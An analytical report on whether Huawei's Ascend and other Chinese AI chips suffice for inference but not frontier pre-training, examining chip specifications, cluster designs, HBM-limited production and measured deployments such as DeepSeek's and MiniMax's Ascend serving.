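# Whether China's domestic AI chips can suffice for inference but not frontier training

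## The claim, and what training and inference each require of a chip

Large AI models run on accelerators, chips that perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. The American company Nvidia makes the leading ones. The US government restricts which of them Nvidia may sell to China, as well as exports of the chipmaking machines and memory that Chinese firms would need to build equivalents. Largely out of necessity, Chinese developers have turned to domestic accelerators, especially the Ascend series from the electronics company Huawei. How well those chips can replace Nvidia's affects what the export controls achieve and how fast Chinese models can improve.

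The usual answer is that Chinese chips are good enough for inference, the running of finished models, but that training the most advanced models still takes Nvidia hardware. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026), published in the South China Morning Post on 17 June, reported that Chinese firms had widely adopted domestic chips for inference, but that there was no known case of a firm pre-training one of China's top models on them. The same article gave five examples of models trained on local chips, so the claim depends heavily on what counts as a "top" model and as "pre-training".

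*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) contrasted success in inference with a struggle over training of every kind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, makes the weaker claim that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. Developers who prefer Nvidia may still be able to manage without it. The situation has also changed since June. In early December, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, listed several large models that Chinese companies say they pre-trained at home.

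### The stages of a model's life

In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The chips run a batch of text through the model to get its predictions (the forward pass), calculate how each parameter contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and adjust the parameters. They repeat this with new batches for weeks or months.

Analysts estimate the total work with a rule of thumb, which Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, also use:

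training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training a model takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token, roughly two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The distinction between active and total parameters matters because most large Chinese models are now mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The rule omits several overheads, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

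Next, in post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour with worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Inference follows and needs only the forward pass, which takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token.

### Why writing an answer leans on memory

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chips read the whole input at once. In decode, they write the output one token at a time, with each new token depending on the ones before it. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe prefill as similar to training, since it is parallel and often limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic, whereas decode is limited by memory.

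The reason is easiest to see in the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. A chip's useful speed cannot exceed the smaller of two numbers:

speed ≤ min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

Here *P* is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, *B* is its memory bandwidth (how fast it can read from its attached memory) and *I* is the number of operations the job performs on each byte it reads. A chip with a peak of 1 PFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations a second) in the 8-bit format FP8 and 4 terabytes a second of bandwidth must do 250 operations per byte to reach its peak. When it decodes for a single user, it does one multiplication and one addition for each one-byte parameter it reads. At two operations per byte, it reaches 8 trillion operations a second, under 1% of its peak. When it processes a 2,000-token prompt, it can use each parameter 2,000 times per read, so its arithmetic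 rate becomes the limit.

Operators narrow the gap by decoding for many users together. On the figures above, reading the parameters would take as long as the arithmetic at about 125 simultaneous requests. A mixture-of-experts model would need more, because its tokens are spread across different experts. But each request also has its own key-value cache, the stored record of the conversation so far, which the chip must reread for every token. Batching cannot share these reads across requests, and with long conversations the cache can become larger than the model itself. Decode is usually limited by bandwidth and prefill by arithmetic, but not always. *SPAD* (2025), a design study for specialised inference chips, found that decode shifts towards an arithmetic limit in large batches, while prefill shifts towards a bandwidth limit when inputs are very short or very long.

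The physical basis for the common claim is that a chip with weak arithmetic and respectable memory loses little performance in decode. But fast memory is what China lacks. The best accelerators use HBM, stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, and Epoch AI identifies HBM as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production.

Inference is also less simple than Feng's phrase "relatively simple process" suggests. Ma and Patterson point out that inference usually ran on one chip before large language models. A big model now has to be spread over many chips, which exchange frequent small messages, so the delay on the links between them matters more than the bandwidth. Mixture-of-experts designs reduce the arithmetic needed for training, but they make inference harder because they require more memory and communication.

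### Why pre-training leans on arithmetic, links and reliability

Pre-training processes text in large batches, so it reuses each parameter many times, as prefill does. Lower peak arithmetic throughput therefore directly lengthens the run or increases the number of chips needed.

Adding chips is the obvious remedy, but the chips must then exchange data over links called the interconnect. No single accelerator can hold a large model and the working data for its training, so developers split the job across thousands. As Wang (2026) explains in *SCOUT*, these accelerators usually work in lockstep. In every iteration they swap partial results and wait for one another, so the slowest sets the pace. Waiting lowers utilisation, the share of a chip's peak rate that does useful model computation, so two clusters with the same total peak rate can deliver very different amounts of training.

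Because the chips work in lockstep, one failure can also stall the whole run, and larger clusters fail more often. If parts fail independently, the expected time to the first failure is the average lifetime of one part divided by the number of parts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for large clusters, cites an estimate for 100,000 GPUs (the usual name for Nvidia-style accelerators) in which each network link lasts five years on average, which puts the first failure about 26 minutes into the run. Wang cites a cluster of roughly 10,000 GPUs with 100 to 230 critical failures a week, or one every 45 to 100 minutes, and a five-month record from another operator in which abnormally slow machines affected 42.5% of jobs. A chip can also return a wrong number without raising an alarm, in which case the cluster averages it into every chip's results and the error ends up in the saved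 copy of the model.

Slower chips also lead to more failures, because a developer needs more of them to match a rival's cluster. A developer who needs four times as many chips can expect four times as many failures, even if each chip is just as reliable.

It is now less certain how binding these requirements are. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) describes a method that divides a cluster into groups that train semi-independently and merge their results in the background, so that a failure halts only one group. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, assuming one interruption per chip per year, conventional training that stops for every fault spent 18% of its time on useful work. A version that can continue without failed chips reached 40%, and sixteen decoupled groups reached 86%. The physical experiments used only thousands of chips. Still, a method that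 tolerates slow links and frequent faults ought to be most useful to whoever has the weaker hardware.

Serving users is more forgiving. An operator runs many separate copies of a model, and when one fails the others carry on.

### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning counts as training, but most of the work is inference. The model generates a batch of answers, called rollouts, and a checker scores them before the system updates the parameters. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey by academics and Huawei engineers, measured rollouts at 49% of the time per step on ordinary requests and 58% on longer reasoning. It also cites other measurements from 70% to over 90%. In *History Rhymes* (2025), the share was 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model, and it passed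 95% when answers could run to 32,000 tokens or more. Answer length explains much of the spread, because longer answers require more decoding. Decoding speed depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

So a chip that is good at inference is already good at a large part of post-training, but not all of it. Gholipour and colleagues stress that a rollout "is not ordinary serving". In the standard arrangement, the slowest answer in a batch delays the next update. The probabilities the generating software assigns to each token also have to match those the training software computes, because small numerical differences can silently distort what the model learns. A laboratory that generated answers on Ascend chips and updated the model on Nvidia's would presumably have to watch for such differences especially carefully. The updates, like training on worked examples, still require the chips to synchronise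 changes across the cluster.

A report that a firm "trained" a model on Chinese chips may therefore describe work that mostly resembles inference. It is weak evidence about pre-training unless the firm specifies which stage of training it ran on them.

### The chips and their software

Four Huawei chips recur in the evidence. The Ascend 910B is the oldest, and the 910C was the company's most capable chip in 2025. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. Huawei built the 950PR for prefill and gave it slower memory that is easier to obtain. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has the higher bandwidth that decode needs. Epoch AI interprets this split as a response to the HBM shortage, which seems right, since slow memory does the least harm in prefill. Other Chinese designers include Cambricon, Hygon, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Biren,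 Moore Threads, Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX. Chinese chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and its much stronger B300.

Programmers use AI chips through a layer of software, which is CUDA for Nvidia's chips and CANN, first released in 2018, for Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI judges CANN far less mature than CUDA, so Ascend chips probably fall further short of their specifications than Nvidia's do. Software matters for inference as well as training. On identical hardware, the choice of inference framework alone can change speed more than tenfold.

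### What "suffice" and "frontier" can mean

The claim that domestic chips "suffice" might mean only that they can complete the job. One finished run shows this, if the developer's account of it is true. The claim might instead mean that they can complete the job with a reasonable amount of chips, electricity, time and engineering work. This is a matter of degree, and what counts as reasonable depends on the company's alternatives. A company that can get enough Nvidia chips compares Ascend with Nvidia, while one that can't compares Ascend with having a smaller model or none.

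The remaining sense is whether China has enough chips to do the work at the scale required. This question applies to both training and inference. A chip might serve a model well and still leave most customers waiting because Huawei cannot make enough of them. National totals also overstate China's capacity for training. Chips from different makers use different software, links and number formats, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several vendors' hardware, whereas inference can be divided among whatever chips are available. They add that the final pre-training run may take a fifth or less of the computation used to develop a model. Experiments and failed attempts use the rest, so a laboratory needs far more chip time than the final run alone requires.

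"Frontier" is just as hard to define. Lawmakers like a fixed threshold. California's 2025 law SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Such a threshold is easy to apply but becomes outdated. Epoch AI warns that regulators who rely on one must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or keep raising it. It can also miss capable models. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Western commentators have called frontier-class, took only about a quarter of SB 53's threshold to pre-train, though they had to guess at the amount of training data.

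A relative definition of "frontier" does not become outdated. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those that were among the ten with the most training compute when they were released. This threshold rises whenever the richest laboratories spend more, so a Chinese developer could improve every year and never reach it.

The third meaning is parity in ability with the best models anywhere. Chinese developers have fallen short of that standard whichever chips they trained on. In a comparison that includes models from December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Most leading Chinese laboratories relied mainly on Nvidia chips in those years, so Ascend alone cannot explain the lag. Shen's version of the claim sets a lower bar than any of these three meanings because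 it concerns only China's own top models.

Whether the claim is true depends on which of these meanings is intended. If a company pre-trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP on Ascend chips and it was as good as the best in China, that would refute the claim as the South China Morning Post stated it in June. But the training run would use only a tenth of the compute in California's threshold, and it would provide almost no evidence about whether Huawei could supply a cluster for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

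## What chip specifications, clusters and production figures imply

Chip specifications and production estimates give a preliminary answer to the questions of cost and quantity. Huawei rotating chairman Eric Xu announced the Ascend 950's main figures in a keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), and Epoch AI has compared them with those of Nvidia's B300. In the 4-bit format FP4, the B300 peaks at 13.5 PFLOPS, 6.75 times the 950's 2 PFLOPS. The memory gap is smaller, at least for one version of the 950. The table adds Tom's Hardware's figures for the older 910C and Epoch AI's median estimates of how many of each chip Huawei will make in 2026.

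| Chip | Peak arithmetic | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Estimated 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.8 PFLOPS (FP16) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2 PFLOPS (FP4) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 750,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 PFLOPS (FP4) | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 320,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 PFLOPS (FP4) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | part of Nvidia's 5.9 million |

Some chips fall short of the roadmap. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4 for the Atlas 350, the card Huawei launched alongside the 950PR. That figure widens the gap to nearly 9 to 1.

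The 950 is also weaker than the 910C by one common measure, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted this in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025 and suggested that Huawei was struggling to make powerful chips domestically. Epoch AI's explanation is similar. TSMC of Taiwan reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, whereas the 950 depends on China's SMIC, so Huawei probably shrank the processor to limit the share lost to defects. However, the 950 can compute directly in FP8, which the 910C cannot. It provides 1 PFLOPS for training in FP8, about half the rate of Nvidia's H100.

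### One request at a time

If a model must read 50 GB of parameters for every token it writes, its maximum speed for a single request is the chip's memory bandwidth divided by 50 GB. That is 160 tokens a second on a B300, 80 on a 950DT and 32 on a 950PR. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, would read about that much per token, since its 104 billion active parameters each take up half a byte in a 4-bit format. The favourable two-to-one ratio therefore holds only for the 950DT. The ratio for the 950PR is five to one, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make more than twice as many 950PRs as 950DTs.

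These figures are upper limits. All 2.8 trillion of K3's parameters have to be held in memory, where they take up about 1.4 TB. That requires at least ten 950DTs with 144 GB each, or fifteen with 96 GB, and the chips lose time exchanging data. Serving many users at once also makes arithmetic speed matter more, and the B300 has a larger lead in arithmetic speed.

The gap in arithmetic speed shows up in prefill, when the model processes the prompt. A model with about 100 billion active parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations to read a 10,000-token prompt, which would take about one second at the 950's peak rate and 0.15 seconds at the B300's. Epoch AI likens the 950PR to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which is less powerful than the B300 and has the same FP4 rate and memory bandwidth as the 950PR.

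The B300's lead over the 950DT is smaller per dollar. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but no more bandwidth. The $20,000 is a guess, and prices have been rising. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that quotes for the 950DT rose by 20–50% in two months, mainly because HBM became more expensive. With an increase of that size, the B300 would offer more bandwidth per dollar too. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, the version of the B300 in Nvidia's large systems, and that a 910C uses about three times as much.

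### From one chip to a training run

Ryan Cunningham's model for Tech Buzz China estimates how chips perform in use. He equates one GB300 with roughly three to five Ascend chips for inference and eight to ten for frontier training. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, reportedly gave investors a ratio of four to one, which is within the range for inference.

When both chips use the same number format, the difference in peak arithmetic speed accounts for a factor of about five in the training ratio. The remaining factor of nearly two comes from differences in how much of that peak each system turns into useful training. This second factor is less certain, and Huawei could reduce it without a better chip by improving its software and making its clusters more reliable.

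Cunningham also estimated how long it would take to pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3 on Ascend chips. The usual rule gives the amount of work:

6 × 104 billion active parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

His own figure is slightly higher, 2.4 × 10²⁵. He concludes that 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days. Half a PFLOPS per chip, 30% utilisation and 75% uptime (the share of elapsed time in which the run makes progress) reproduce his result:

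2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (50,000 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 0.75 × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 49 days

The same number of GB300s could theoretically finish in about five days.

Several of these inputs are assumptions. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used, so Cunningham took the 35 trillion tokens from LongCat-2.0, a model by the Chinese delivery company Meituan. The 30% utilisation comes from a run Huawei reported on about 6,000 Ascend chips, and a cluster eight times larger might have lower utilisation. The uptime is the top of the 40–75% range he considered for LongCat-2.0. At 40%, the run would take 92 days. His full range for the K3-sized run is 33 to 146 days.

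The assumed rate of half a PFLOPS may be too cautious, because it is roughly the 950DT's rate in 16-bit arithmetic, and the chip's FP8 rate is twice that. If the developer could do all the work in FP8 at the same utilisation, the run would take about 25 days.

A 90-day run would need only about 27,000 chips. But if the 49-day run on 50,000 chips is at most a fifth of the whole programme's computation, the programme would take at least 245 days on the same chips. This is consistent with Cunningham's conclusion that a mostly domestic programme on K3's scale would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 class for much of a year.

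Larger models would need many more chips. On the same assumptions, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would take about 113,000 950DTs. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 1.1 million, more than three times the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Both figures would be higher if utilisation fell as the cluster grew.

### Making up for weak chips with large machines

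In his 2025 speech, Xu said he expected mainland China to lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, so Huawei would get its computing power by linking many chips made with the processes available to it. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 chips in one rack. Huxiu reports that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of the 384-chip systems by September 2026.

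The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is much larger, with up to 8,192 950DTs in 160 cabinets. Its peak FP4 performance equals that of about 17 NVL72 racks filled with B300s. Huawei connects the chips with UnifiedBus, a single communication protocol for processors, memory, storage and switches. In a September session with journalists, transcribed in Wallstreetcn's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达*, Xu said that each chip in an NVL72 has 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth inside the rack but only 0.2 TB/s once data leaves it, whereas UnifiedBus provides up to 0.8 TB/s between racks. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm HiSilicon, added that switching between Nvidia's two protocols takes microseconds, while data passes between the corresponding parts of Huawei's network in about 150 nanoseconds.

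Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive at the system level, but emphasises the trade-offs. In an NVL72 rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at once. Huawei managed the same with 384 chips, though at less than half the bandwidth per chip. It cannot do this with 8,192, so it arranges them in layers: 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a group and eight groups to a SuperPoD. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while data for distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. Huawei's advertised interconnect bandwidth is therefore the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may reach distant chips more slowly. Huawei has not published the bandwidth between the two halves of a SuperPoD, which would help outsiders judge the design.

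Both companies' networks get slower as the distance between chips grows. Nvidia's slows sharply at the edge of the rack, while Huawei's slows in stages across a much larger machine. Huawei's design should work best when software can keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Mixture-of-experts inference looks promising because operators can spread the experts over many chips and the messages between them are tiny. Pre-training puts more load on the network because its updates span the whole cluster.

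Huawei plans to join SuperPoDs into still larger clusters. It said in a statement carried by LiveNews.co.nz, *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), that it was deploying and testing one with 256,000 cards. Liao told the journalists that this size suits both the memory needs of models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters and the power supply of a Chinese data-centre campus. On Cunningham's assumptions, such a cluster could pre-train a K3-sized model in about ten days, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take over a year.

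Probably not all 256,000 cards were in place in September. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD uses 950DTs, and a full cluster would take 80% of Epoch AI's estimate of 950DT production for all of 2026. At the same session, Xu said that 950DT SuperPoDs were still in testing and that volume supply would begin around the turn of the year. The 256,000 figure is probably the planned size, unless Epoch AI has badly underestimated production.

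Huawei has also brought its next chips forward. It now plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). ServerNews reports in *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) that the 960DT will have 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than Nvidia's B300. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has 22 TB/s. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, accounted for the faster schedule and still expected Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030.

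The new SuperPoD will have 4,096 chips instead of the planned 15,488. Experts cited in SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) interpret the cut as a sign of limited production and scarce HBM. That is plausible, but stronger chips also reduce the need for such a large machine, and a smaller one is less affected by slow long-distance links.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Because each Ascend is also much weaker, Huawei's estimated output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range that most favours Huawei.

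Memory is the main constraint. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026, mostly on 910Cs. The 950PR probably doesn't use HBM. Epoch AI attributes 240,000 of the 320,000 950DTs to Chinese-made HBM and 80,000 to smuggled HBM, though it calls the smuggling figure highly speculative.

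In Epoch AI's model, HBM production at CXMT, China's largest memory maker, rises from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even so, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach 11%. すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) reported in November that Huawei would present its own HBM design at a chip conference in February. A new design could improve each stack, but Huawei would still need a manufacturer with enough capacity to make it.

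McGuire had used a different method to reach a similar conclusion. He assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, which he considered very aggressive estimates. Huawei's computing output would still fall from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia would be making more and better chips. He argued that Huawei could therefore build few of the large systems it advertises, and that Washington should keep its export controls.

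China could still have enough chips for a particular job even if its output is only a small share of Nvidia's worldwide output. On Cunningham's assumptions, a K3-sized training run takes about 2.5 million chip-days. Huawei's 320,000 950DTs would supply 117 million chip-days if they all ran for a year, enough for more than forty such runs or about nine full development programmes. One laboratory could get what it needs if suppliers gave it priority. McGuire's point about growth is harder to answer. He estimated that the computing power used for frontier training runs has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018, far faster than Huawei can expand production.

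Those forty runs would leave no 950DTs for serving users. Huawei designed the chip for both decode and training, so the two uses compete for a scarce supply, and a single 50,000-chip training cluster would take about a sixth of the year's total. Huawei's position relative to Nvidia is not much better when measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates the bandwidth of Ascend chips with Chinese-made HBM at 1.4% of Nvidia's total for 2026. Adding the rest of Huawei's expected output, at the bandwidths in the table, raises the share to between 5% and 6%.

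A shortage of chips therefore limits inference as well as training, though individual companies can still serve large models. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's larger V4 model, V4 Pro, and that DeepSeek's paid services handle 3 to 10 trillion a day. Those 16,000 chips are about 1% of Huawei's annual output. The shortage comes from the combined demand of all the Chinese companies that want chips. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that buyers had taken all the available 910Cs. Xu said in September that supply, more than demand, would determine how widely customers used the 950DT. He expected supply and demand to balance worldwide around 2029, and somewhat later in China.

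### What the calculations leave out

Every estimate of delivered performance here depends on an assumed utilisation figure, and the uncertainty is at least as large for inference as for training. Epoch AI cites a test in which two software frameworks, running on the same kind of Nvidia rack at the same speed per user, produced 1,920 and 9,228 tokens a second per chip. That difference is larger than the bandwidth gap between a 950DT and a B300, so a performance ratio based on specifications could be much too high or much too low.

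Failure rates are just as hard to determine. Huawei says it cut daily training failures by 70%, but as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham note, it gave no starting figure. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether assuming 75% uptime on 50,000 Ascends is cautious or generous.

Developers can also reduce the computation a model needs or design it for a particular chip. K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it used all of them, pre-training would take about 27 times as much computation, and the 49-day run would last more than three and a half years. Sparse designs like this save computation on Nvidia's chips too, so they make capable models more affordable without changing the performance ratio between Huawei's and Nvidia's hardware. Designing a model for a particular chip can change that ratio. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) describe how DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference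 on Ascend, but a comparison of peak rates doesn't measure the resulting gain in speed.

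## What has been measured on domestic chips: serving, post-training and pre-training

In a 2025 paper, Huawei reported its own tests of serving DeepSeek-R1 on its CloudMatrix 384. Each Ascend 910C generated 1,943 tokens a second, and users waited less than 50 milliseconds per token. By December 2026 Huawei's customers had also begun to publish figures, and DeepSeek's came from a live service.

### DeepSeek's live service

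On 1 December DeepSeek released the Ascend code of DeepInfer, its inference software. The company said in its announcement that DeepInfer was handling large-scale user traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950DTs (reproduced in 金融界's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, 2026). 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that requests averaged 98,440 tokens of input, the median wait for the first token of the answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at 137.9 tokens a second. These figures cover two hours of traffic on the day of the announcement, according to Faisal's *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (2026).

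A 277-millisecond wait is remarkably short for a prompt of 98,000 tokens, and caching explains most of it. In a long conversation or an agent's task, each request repeats nearly all of the one before, so the service can keep the key-value cache and read only the new text. DeepSeek found 97.2% of its input tokens already in the cache. That left few tokens to process:

98,440 × 0.028 ≈ 2,760 new tokens per request

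At full load, each chip processed 26,030 uncached tokens a second, so it would need about 0.11 seconds for the new tokens and 3.8 seconds for the whole prompt. Someone who submitted a new document of that length would wait much longer than 277 milliseconds unless DeepSeek divided the work among many chips. Caching saves just as much work on Nvidia hardware, so the short wait is mostly evidence of good software and repetitive traffic.

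The output speed is better evidence about the chip, although V4.1 Flash belongs to the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 model lines. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) gives the closest Nvidia figure, 848 tokens a second for the same model on a GB300 rack. That is six times DeepSeek's speed, but a single agent was using the rack, while DeepSeek was serving many customers at once, and operators routinely give up speed per user to serve more users. The same rack had reached only 596 tokens a second about a month earlier, so results for both companies' chips can quickly go out of date.

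DeepSeek also calculated that each 950DT brought in about 118 yuan (roughly $17) an hour at its off-peak prices. At that rate, the chip would earn back the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes it costs in about seven weeks of continuous use. The true payback period is longer, because DeepSeek also has to pay for servers, networking, electricity and staff, and demand varies. Even so, the calculation suggests that serving a model on Ascend can be profitable, though it doesn't show whether Nvidia chips would be more profitable.

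### MiniMax M4 and the missing comparison

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, released its M4 model two days later. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports that M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, with 66 billion active for each token. According to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (2026), a 950DT running M4 decodes 1,589 tokens a second when each user receives 100 tokens a second. That is about 16 simultaneous users per chip. MiniMax has also deployed M4 on large systems of linked Zhenwu M890 chips from Alibaba's T-Head.

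The same article puts M4's throughput on a 950DT at three times that of Kimi K3.1 on a GB300, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports the weaker claim that M4 on the 950DT matches rival models on the GB300.

Neither test isolates the effect of the chip, because the model changes too. The earlier Kimi K3 has 1.6 times as many active parameters as M4, so it needs more memory traffic and arithmetic for each token. Models also differ in how much key-value cache they keep for each user. Downing reports that M4 moves some of this cache to solid-state drives because HBM is scarce, which would let a chip with limited memory serve more users. The Xinhua article credits M4's architecture for the high throughput.

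A fair comparison of the chips would run M4 on both. The GB300 would probably win by a wide margin, since it has twice the memory bandwidth and, by the Xinhua article's figures, more than seven times the computing power. But MiniMax's result matters to a company that cannot buy GB300s. If a developer can redesign a model to suit the 950DT without making it less capable, the hardware gap will affect its users less.

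### What happened on one ordinary machine

Most organisations don't have DeepSeek's engineers, and *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, gives a less favourable account. Yu served two workloads based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a single machine with 16 Ascend 910s. In one, the model graded answers from twenty other language models on questions about values and safety. The other combined the model with an image encoder to answer questions about pictures.

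Yu had to make twelve changes to vLLM-Ascend, the Ascend version of a popular open-source inference engine, before the workloads would start and give correct answers. Some of the bugs crashed the program, but others were harder to find. For example, when Yu split the image model into two successive stages, the software merged data streams that should have stayed separate, which corrupted the answers without raising an error.

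Yu also disabled two communication shortcuts that did not work with image inputs. The safest configuration for the grading model left out speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small component guess the next tokens and the main model check them. Under sustained load, memory-addressing faults intermittently crashed the server, so Yu added a program that checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. The grading service reached its highest throughput at about four simultaneous streams of requests. At six or more, requests piled up and total throughput fell.

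Both workloads eventually ran correctly. The image model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, at least matching the reference version of the same model. Yu concluded that engineering time was the main cost of using the platform, ahead of the price of the hardware.

The study covered one machine running one generation of software, and Yu chose workloads that used the system's least tested features. Yu did not run the same workloads on Nvidia chips. The study therefore documents real problems, but it doesn't show how many more of them an Ascend user should expect than an Nvidia user, or how much they reduce throughput relative to Nvidia.

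Some of these problems may no longer apply. Yu used version 0.13 of vLLM-Ascend. Alauda's *MiniMax-M2.5 (W8A8)*, a software vendor's deployment guide, covers version 0.23 on 16 Ascend 910B3s, with tests at up to 32 simultaneous requests. But that model has only about 10 billion active parameters, and Alauda left out speculative decoding. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested the newer 950PR in October and called Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed". They wrote this three weeks after DeepSeek released Ascend support for six of the programming tools and libraries it uses.

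The disagreement is partly about whether DeepSeek's experience or Yu's is more representative. DeepSeek wrote its own software for a model it knew thoroughly, and Huawei's engineers had helped with the previous version. Shan and colleagues describe how Huawei overlapped computation and communication to speed up V4 on the 950DT from the day of its release. Yu used a general-purpose engine on an older chip, with combinations of features that nobody seemed to have tested. DeepSeek has published DeepInfer under an open licence, which gives others some of its advantage, at least for models that resemble DeepSeek's.

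### Post-training DeepSeek-V4

The AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute (SLAI) has tried both conventional training and reinforcement learning on Ascend 910Cs. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), the team adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to improve its operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. They trained the model first on more text, as in pre-training, and then on worked examples. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 70.2% to 77.3%.

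The more important result is utilisation. With the public training recipe, the 910Cs achieved only 11.67% of their peak rate. The team raised this to 34.22% by dividing the model differently among the chips, coordinating them better with the ordinary processors that control them, and rewriting kernels, the small programs that perform individual operations. Cunningham's assumption of 30% for large Ascend runs is therefore achievable on a difficult model. But a laboratory that used the public recipe unchanged would need about three times as many chips, or three times as long, for the same training.

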